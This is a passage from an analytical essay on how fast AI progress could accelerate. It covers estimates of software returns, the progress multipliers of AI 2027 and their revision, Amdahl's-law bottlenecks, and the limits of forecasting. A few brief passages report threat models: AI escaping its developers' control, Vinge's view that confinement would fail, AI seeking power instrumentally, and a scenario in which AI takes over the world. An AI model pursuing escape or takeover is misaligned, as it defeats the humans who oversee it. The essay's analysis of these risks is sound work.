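When r is 2, successive doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months. The first ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good, and all the later ones together take less than three weeks. A ceiling on software would stop the process, but the explosion would last about as long with a ceiling of a thousand times the starting level as with one of a million times, unless progress slowed well before the ceiling.

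The bottom row is Yudkowsky's series with a shorter first step. Each doubling can take half as long as the one before only if r is infinite, so his series is the extreme case in which research never gets harder.

The change at r = 1 is less abrupt than its common description as the threshold for an intelligence explosion suggests. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8 lengthens the first ten doublings from about three years to about twelve, and a thousandfold improvement in twelve years would still be remarkable. The starting pace also matters, because halving the length of the first doubling halves every figure in the table. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that software already improves about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

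### Estimates of r and of the limits

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of total research, so the result depends on how fast they think software has improved. Many used threefold a year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider too low in their Forethought paper on feedback loops. Replacing threefold with tenfold slightly more than doubles r, because the logarithm of 10 is about 2.1 times the logarithm of 3.

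The correction could also go the other way. Epoch AI's newsletter discusses experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when both were trained with a small amount of computing power, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much. Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore come from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it. The experiments imply progress of about 2.2-fold a year, but only if their results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

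An estimate of r = 1.2 based on threefold annual progress would fall to about 0.9 if annual progress were 2.2-fold and rise to about 2.5 if it were tenfold. Uncertainty about this one input is enough to move r from below the threshold to far above it.

Better data are scarce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates returns in several kinds of software, including computer chess, and notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to the lack of strong evidence. Researchers also extrapolate the formula far beyond the data. They fit it to decades in which research effort grew gradually, then apply it to a period in which effort might grow a thousandfold in two years.

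Davidson has used r in several models. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess in 2022 was that r would be about 2 once AI did all AI research. One of his models divides software and hardware research into many tasks and calculates how progress changes as AI takes over more of them. With his original settings, it predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

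The ceiling on software is even harder to estimate than r. Replying to readers of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the pair said the paper's estimate came from asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond the human brain's. The same author called the estimate especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

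The derivation also assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even without extra chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this assumption and gives an early example of the loop. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the time for training language models by 1%. Even if such a gain came every month, training speed would take almost six years to double.

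### Progress multipliers in AI 2027

A progress multiplier is the number of years of progress at the old pace that happen in one calendar year. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, made the idea well known. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future, written so that readers can check its steps. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the model behind the fastest chapters of *AI 2027*.

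Their multiplier applies only to AI software. If it is 5, the leading company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI built after 2024. Both cases exclude large increases in computing power, so a multiplier of 5 does not mean that AI as a whole improves five times as fast, let alone that five times as many events happen in the world.

The model has four stages. A superhuman coder matches a company's best programmer but works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including deciding which experiments to run. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in every kind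 of mental work.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a multiplier and the time that humans alone would need to reach the next stage. The table gives their median estimates, assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story.

| Stage | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to next stage | Calendar years to next stage | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
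| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 0.3 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

Humans alone would need a total of 118 years to get through the stages, but in the model they take about 13 months. For example, going from the second stage to the third would take humans 19 years. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 over that period, with a typical value of about 80, and 19 years divided by 80 is about three months. The simulation gives about three and a half months.

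The inputs are much less certain than they look in the table. To get the first multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but that waiting for experiments and discussing the results would not speed up much. They multiplied several guesses, including a factor of 1.5 to 3 for letting the most important team use all the company's chips at once, and a factor of 0.8 to 1 for the blind spots that identical copies share. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

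An extended version of this method gave a speed-up of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and chose 25 instead, because two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. The agreement between those two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which came from a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One method also relied on five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose estimates of the speed-up in a similar situation ranged from 1.5 to 20 times.

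The 19 years come from an argument about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher would take ten years' worth of human research, and that building a superhuman one would take five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next stage is twice as large a step, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, or 19 more years of research. If the superhuman AI had taken ten more years instead of five, the next stage would have taken 60 years instead of 19.

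Their 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. So their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

The most important assumption is about "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected sharply diminishing returns without better taste, because the company would run short of chips and experiments would take time. They guessed that AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times as well as the best people, measured by the resulting progress. Nearly all of the 118 years fall in the two stages that depend most on how far AI's taste can exceed that of the best people, and nobody has direct evidence about those stages.

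### How the story spaces its events

The chapters of *AI 2027* cover less time as the multiplier rises. The first five, from "Mid 2025" to "Late 2026", cover several months each. From January 2027, every month has its own chapter.

This change is modest compared with the rise in the multiplier. In the version of the story where the AI race continues, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The multiplier rises 400-fold over that period, while each chapter still covers a month. If the rate of events in the story were proportional to the multiplier, and every chapter held the same number of events, the December chapter would cover less than two hours.

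The story then slows down. Superintelligence exists by the end of 2027, but AI does not take over the world until 2030. AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Lifland, discusses why this takes so long. The multiplier therefore sets how quickly the AI in the story improves, while the speed at which companies, governments and armies react is a separate assumption. Someone who accepted every number in the takeoff model could still write a story with far fewer or far more political events in 2027.

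### The revised model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original forecast and gives a slower median takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as fast as the old model's median.

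Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The old model derived that rate from a guess about how long the first stage would take. The new one uses data on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to expert human performance at various tasks. It also includes growth in computing power, so superintelligence can still arrive fairly soon in simulations where the software loop alone would fade. Lifland's overall estimate is a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of AI automating all of a company's coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

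The project also found a mistake in its model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. Like Yudkowsky's series, the model assumed that research never gets harder, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would grow twice as fast forever. The project had made this assumption without noticing. Correcting it, and lowering the estimates of how much AIs help researchers before that stage, delayed the forecast arrival by about two years. With other changes, the median settings now put it in December 2031 instead of January 2027.

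The project says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on its start date, and he thinks how to model takeoff is now a bigger question than the value of any parameter. A date that can move by almost five years when its modelers revise their equations and settings is hard to give much weight. The more durable result is that the simulations vary widely, with the explosion taking months in some and fading out in others.

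### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader claim than Kokotajlo and Lifland but expect a much smaller speed-up. They think AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, a progress multiplier of at least 10 for technology as a whole.

Their argument is based on the supply of researchers. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after the main training may have added another factor of three. They estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will start to grow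 at roughly the AI rate. This can happen even if r doesn't exceed 1, because the number and quality of chips are also growing.

The argument can also hold even if research has quite severe diminishing returns. Suppose that research productivity halves with every 13 years of progress at today's pace, as Bloom and his colleagues' figure for the American economy suggests. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to start at ten times its present level and double every 1.3 years, reaching about 2,000 times its present level by the end of the decade. After the initial jump, this requires growth of about 70% a year, far slower than recent growth in AI. So the argument depends less on how hard ideas are to find than on whether AI can do the work of human researchers, including those in laboratories and factories.

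MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. Thirty countries become independent in a single year.

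In this version of history, every kind of event happens ten times as often. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would notice. Problems arise because some things don't speed up. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

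MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask readers to imagine that technology changes at its actual historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand each invention, argue about it and agree on rules. AI advisers might help a good deal, but people would still have to read the advice and make up their minds.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months. The US holds 25 presidential elections in a century, but it would hold only two or three in a decade that produced a century's worth of inventions.

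Different kinds of events would speed up by different amounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Over the same decade, the number of mathematical proofs might rise far more than tenfold, the number of newly approved drugs much less, and the number of elections not at all.

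## The view that slow parts of the world limit the pace of events

If research speeds up while drug trials and elections stay on their old timetables, the slow processes may determine how many notable events happen in a year. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the best-known version of this view. They accept that AI may improve very quickly, but they expect it to change the economy and society over decades.

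### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects would be gradual even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because benefits and harms come mostly from use. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they are not predicting that AI will matter little. They distinguish four processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the broader social process through which its use spreads.

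The main historical example for this view is electric power, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had laid out their factories around a single large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came only when owners rearranged their factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed people.

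Products also have to improve through use, which is slow when mistakes cause harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This has taken more than two decades because a car can't safely learn by crashing. Hospitals have reasons for caution too. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on doctors having already suspected the condition.

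Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that faster research always brings more new ideas. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, but they point to work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. The number of papers could therefore rise steeply while the number of important new ideas stays flat or falls.

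In July 2026 Narayanan updated the argument in a conference talk, which he published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He called the slowest stage "adaptation", meaning changes in how companies and whole industries organize work. He thinks it takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. He now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a weaker claim than the 2025 one, which was supposed to hold however much methods sped up. But he still thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles are outside it.

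### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind this view comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel. Let p be the share of a job's original time that goes to the part that speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. Then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

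Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of those hours of work a hundred times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9 and the other ten stay the same, so the job takes 10.9 hours, which is only about nine times as fast.

| Share of the job that speeds up | That part is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
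| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does 90% of a job a hundred times as fast, speeding up that 90% further hardly helps. Extending the same speed-up to 99% of the job makes the whole job more than five times as fast as it was with 90%.

Medicine has some of the slowest steps. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, according to Narayanan. If a drug needs five years of laboratory work and then ten years of trials, instant laboratory work would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Similarly, if design takes a tenth of the total time for a construction project, an AI that designs the building instantly would speed up the project by only 11%, because crews still have to dig foundations and wait for concrete to harden.

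However, event density depends on how many jobs finish each year, and Amdahl's law only describes how long one job takes. A ten-year trial delays a drug by ten years, but many trials can run at once. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, and hospitals could recruit enough patients, regulators might approve ten times as many drugs a year after a ten-year delay.

Courts are limited by how many cases judges can hear. Narayanan notes that AI has made it much easier to file lawsuits. If filings rose tenfold and the number of judges stayed the same, the backlog would grow, but the number of judgments per year might barely change. Elections are even more rigid because the law usually fixes their dates.

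A slow step can delay a rise in event density without preventing it, unless the step also has limited capacity. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples concern delay, but they also expect some limits on capacity, because they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly increase the number of experiments on people.

### Writing software and releasing it

Software engineering is a good test of the argument because programmers adopted AI quickly and face few regulations. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose at each stage of the work when developers used all the tools available.

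| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, which cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

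The result is roughly consistent with Amdahl's law. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of software engineering work. If AI made that third instant, the whole job would be 1.5 times as fast. Releases differ a lot in size, so the closeness of 1.3 to 1.5 shouldn't be taken too seriously.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with more human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and assembling it. If the supply from the earlier stage became unlimited, output at the next stage would rise by a factor of

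(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when its supply from the earlier stage rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, unlimited supply raises output by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, output slightly more than doubles. These limits are much tighter than those from Amdahl's law because the calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed. In Amdahl's example, workers who finish the coding early spend the time they save on whatever remains. The researchers acknowledge that developers would move their effort around in practice, so the real limit should be looser than their formula suggests.

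They also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. In either case, counting launches gives a much higher event density than counting apps that many people use.

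The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. This is a serious gap, because a company can use AI to write a program for its own staff without publishing a release. Software is also the most advanced application of generative AI, so the figures may not apply to other work.

### Jobs and growth

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people can take responsibility for. AI has greatly shortened the building stage. They expect people to remain heavily involved in the other two even if AI becomes much more capable, partly because laws and customers hold people accountable for the result.

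Employment figures gathered in June 2026 show no mass replacement of workers by AI. New York State asks companies that announce large layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May only one company, Nespresso, had said it was, and its layoffs covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies fill in the form themselves, so this could be an undercount. American employment of software engineers was still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimated that growth was about three percentage points a year slower than it would have been without AI. If that gap lasted five years, there would be about 14% fewer of these jobs than without AI. But when companies hire fewer people, there may be no single event to count.

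The writer Richard Hanania distinguishes predicting that AI will improve very fast from predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks the people who predicted fast improvement were clearly right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. He asks where the growth and the job losses are. The distinction also affects how much to trust a forecaster, because someone can understand AI research very well and know little about how hospitals buy software.

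Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at around 2% a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains this with "weak links". Computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones argues that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

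Estimates of how long this will take vary widely. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) uses American data on past automation to project the effects of AI. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper suggests that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable sometime after 2100. A 4% gain over 14 years is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be hard to notice in the statistics. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which itself predicts at least 30%. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in under six years at 13%, and in under three at 30%.

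The history of computers is good evidence that one input can become extremely cheap without transforming economic growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might also learn to do the tasks that computers left to people. The disagreement is mostly about how many of those tasks people will still have to do, and for how long.

### Whether GDP would show the change in time

GDP could also be a poor guide to the events that matter most. It measures the market value of what people produce, and automation tends to make things cheaper. If AI made a valuable service almost free, GDP might barely reflect it even if everyone used it.

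Power can also shift before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated many of the world's sea routes, but growth did not accelerate sharply until the Industrial Revolution. Someone who watched only growth rates would have missed one of the largest political changes in history. AI could change the balance of military power, or escape its developers' control, while growth is still around 2% a year.

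Jones also argues that useful work may need every link in a chain to hold, while one broken link can be enough to cause a disaster. An AI that is excellent at software and mediocre at everything else might do little for growth but still help a criminal hack the financial system. Weak links could therefore slow the benefits of AI and speed up its harms. If Jones is right, the density of serious incidents could rise years before the density of useful inventions.

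Ordinary GDP growth is reasonable evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but it is weak evidence about whether dangerous events are becoming more frequent, and weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AIs automate AI research. Before then, ordinary growth is compatible with both sides' views.

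### Ways around the slow steps

People can reorganize work to avoid a bottleneck. Demirer suggests that software companies form smaller teams, move people from writing code to releasing and maintaining it, and use AI to reduce approval paperwork. Narayanan himself speculates that AI could lead to software made separately for each person or team, perhaps without software companies. In that case the number of public releases might stay low while the way people use computers changes completely.

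Reorganizing around a new technology can bring large gains but take decades, as it did with electricity. New companies might adapt to AI faster because they can organize themselves around it from the start, as a new factory could around electric motors. But a new drug company would still have to run clinical trials, and a new law firm would have to wait for a court date.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued instead that companies weren't using AI more widely because the models lacked necessary abilities, and that talk of slow diffusion was an excuse. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for event density. If missing abilities are the main obstacle, better models could remove it in many industries at about the same time. If the obstacles are mostly laws and habits, each industry would change on its own schedule.

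Narayanan's evidence partly supports Patel. His team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might succeed at the same 70% of its tasks every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task, so someone would have to check all of its work. Narayanan treats reliability as separate from capability, but AI companies could improve reliability in the laboratory, which would remove one of the slow steps he describes.

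AI research may have unusually few slow steps, since it needs no patients or building permits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce AI capable enough to make the limits Narayanan and Kapoor propose irrelevant. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a key assumption of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that each round of AI progress must wait for people to deploy the previous one widely. If laboratories can make progress without waiting, slow adoption will not slow AI research.

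Under Amdahl's law, the largest speed-ups still require almost every part of the research to get faster. *AI 2027* gives a superintelligent AI researcher a progress multiplier of 250. This is possible only if work that doesn't speed up took no more than 0.4% of the original research time, or about ten minutes of a 40-hour week. A multiplier of 2,000 leaves just over one minute. Defenders of the forecast reply that AI would by then be better than people at every part of the research, so no human steps would remain. It might also choose experiments so well that it needed far fewer of them. This is a fair reply about human work, but the computer time for experiments would still have to shrink by the same factor.

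Narayanan and Kapoor found little sign of such complete automation in their own tests. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that reports early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are too few to show how long that will remain true.

### What the view predicts for event density

The view is consistent with almost any rate of events in AI capability, even new models and record scores every week, though Narayanan and Kapoor think progress in methods has some speed limits too.

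On this view, discoveries should speed up unevenly, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect, with mathematics well ahead of medicine. Approvals of new drugs should rise later and by less, because each drug must go through trials with limited places for patients. Event density in ordinary life should rise slowly over decades, with industries changing at different times. The view still allows for bursts of particular events, such as app launches or lawsuits, where AI does the step that used to limit their number.

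The view is hard to refute with news about AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They also expect people to move to new kinds of work as machines take over the old ones, so the survival of some human jobs could always count as support. Testing the view therefore requires predictions about what will happen by specific dates.

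Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will be adopted slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals or courts across a country would contradict this prediction if they let new AI systems make important decisions without human review within a few years of the systems' invention. Contradicting the view that slow parts limit the pace of software would require the number of releases people use to start rising about as fast as the amount of code. Several years of economic growth above 10% before the mid-2030s would be very strong evidence against the view that the changes will take decades.

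Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. If AI did prove meaningfully better, it would undermine their claim that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at such tasks, but it would not shorten drug trials.

The most informative test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would come after AI has automated AI research, which their critics consider the case most favorable to an explosion. If most industries still needed decades to change, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about that case.

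## The view that concrete prediction fails during rapid change

Dated predictions are the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but some writers doubt that anyone can make useful predictions once technology changes fast enough. Their arguments differ in how much they prove. Forecasting gets harder if errors grow for forecasts made the same length of time ahead, but it becomes impossible only if no method does better than an uninformed guess, such as giving every outcome an equal chance.

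### Minds greater than the forecaster's

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reported that writers who tried to work out what technology could really do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Vinge expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones, and he called their arrival the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their models of the world.

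The argument for this view is that if you could predict exactly what a smarter mind would do in every situation, you could do the same things yourself and would be just as smart. This is hard to dispute as a claim about exact actions. The novelists' trouble is less relevant to forecasting, because a novelist has to invent what the characters think and do, while someone forecasting when such minds will arrive or how much electricity they will use does not.

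Vinge made several forecasts of this kind himself. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected it to speed up progress enormously and thought attempts to confine it would fail.

In a mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge put his claim more mildly, saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Among some scenarios, he ranked a very fast takeoff involving many small, distributed systems first. He ranked no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge's concept now seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

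The programmer Hal Finney questioned the common comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. Butterflies know nothing about human society, but they avoid large animals, which often helps them escape people with nets. Lice and cockroaches do well in human homes. Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple things about much greater minds. However, insects evolved their useful instincts through natural selection over many generations, and even those instincts didn't prepare cockroaches for insecticide. People have had no similar chance to adapt to superhuman AI.

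### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky refined Vinge's argument with an example from chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident about the result than about any single move. Yudkowsky calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty".

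Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. Your forecast is well calibrated but nearly useless, with a Brier score of 0.95 on the 0-to-2 scale. If you also give Deep Blue a 95% chance of beating an amateur, and it wins, that forecast scores 0.005.

Arbital also describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect RandomBlue to lose to a decent opponent. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that the move is better than you realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You therefore can't work out the likely result from the move probabilities alone, and you can predict the result without being able to predict the individual moves well.

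The table applies this distinction to superhuman AI.

| Subject | Forecasts that Vinge's argument rules out | Forecasts that it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | The exact design that a superhuman AI will choose for its successor | Whether the successor will be more capable |
| Conflict | The tactics that the AI will use | Whether it will beat a much weaker opponent |
| Physical limits | How it will use the available chips and energy | Roughly how many chips and how much energy there will be |
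| Arrival | The discovery that finally makes it possible, if AI finds it by outthinking people | The approximate date |

The forecasts in the right-hand column can still be wrong. The chess forecast works because Deep Blue's goal is known and one player is much stronger than the other. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that the *AI 2027* team had to choose specific goals for the AIs in its story and gave its choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If several countries had equally capable AIs with conflicting goals, their capability alone would not be enough to predict which would win.

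Forecasters may still be able to predict what an AI will do as a means to its ends. If people found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. An AI might similarly seek energy and computing power whatever its final goals.

How predictable an agent is also depends on the setting. Perfect play in a very simple game, such as tic-tac-toe, is easy to predict because people already know the best moves. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that the novice knows it won't knock the board over. An AI that can act in the wider world has many more options, so it is harder to justify confidence about what it won't do.

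### Changes that alter one another

Forecasts could also fail if too many things changed at once, even without superhuman minds. Suppose three events are likely in the next year: a serious cyberattack by AI agents, a national election and a new law on AI. If the attack comes first, voters may elect politicians who promise a strict law. If the law comes first, it may prevent the attack, or it may fail to and its supporters may get the blame. The three events can happen in six orders, and each order could lead to different events the year after.

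| Number of events | Possible orders if all of them happen | Possible orders if any of them might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 326 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 9,864,101 |

Going from three events a year to ten multiplies the number of possible orders in which they could happen by about 600,000. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to forecast the exact sequence.

Some things remain predictable even when there are many possible outcomes. Ten dice can land in about 60 million ways, yet their total will be between 25 and 45 about 95% of the time. High and low rolls tend to cancel out because the dice don't affect one another. Similarly, if a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will be right, but on average eight will be.

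The main difficulty is that some interactions make errors grow. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position five times as precisely would add only one bounce to the forecast. It becomes impossible to predict the ball's path, though anyone can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table.

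Nobody has measured a comparable multiplier for politics or technology, and some interactions in those fields reduce uncertainty. If one company cancels a data center, a rival may buy the chips, leaving total computing power almost unchanged. So interactions are a much stronger reason to doubt forecasts of which company will do something first than forecasts of whether any company will do it by a certain year.

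### Reactions to events and to forecasts

Forecasts about AI, unlike forecasts of planets' movements, can change the events they predict, because governments and companies read them. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. A frightening forecast could lead governments to prevent what it describes. It could also speed companies up by persuading them that they are in a race.

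Government intervention could change dates a lot. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. If that estimate is right, someone who forecasts 2030 could be right about all the technology and still have up to a 20% chance of missing the date by about a decade.

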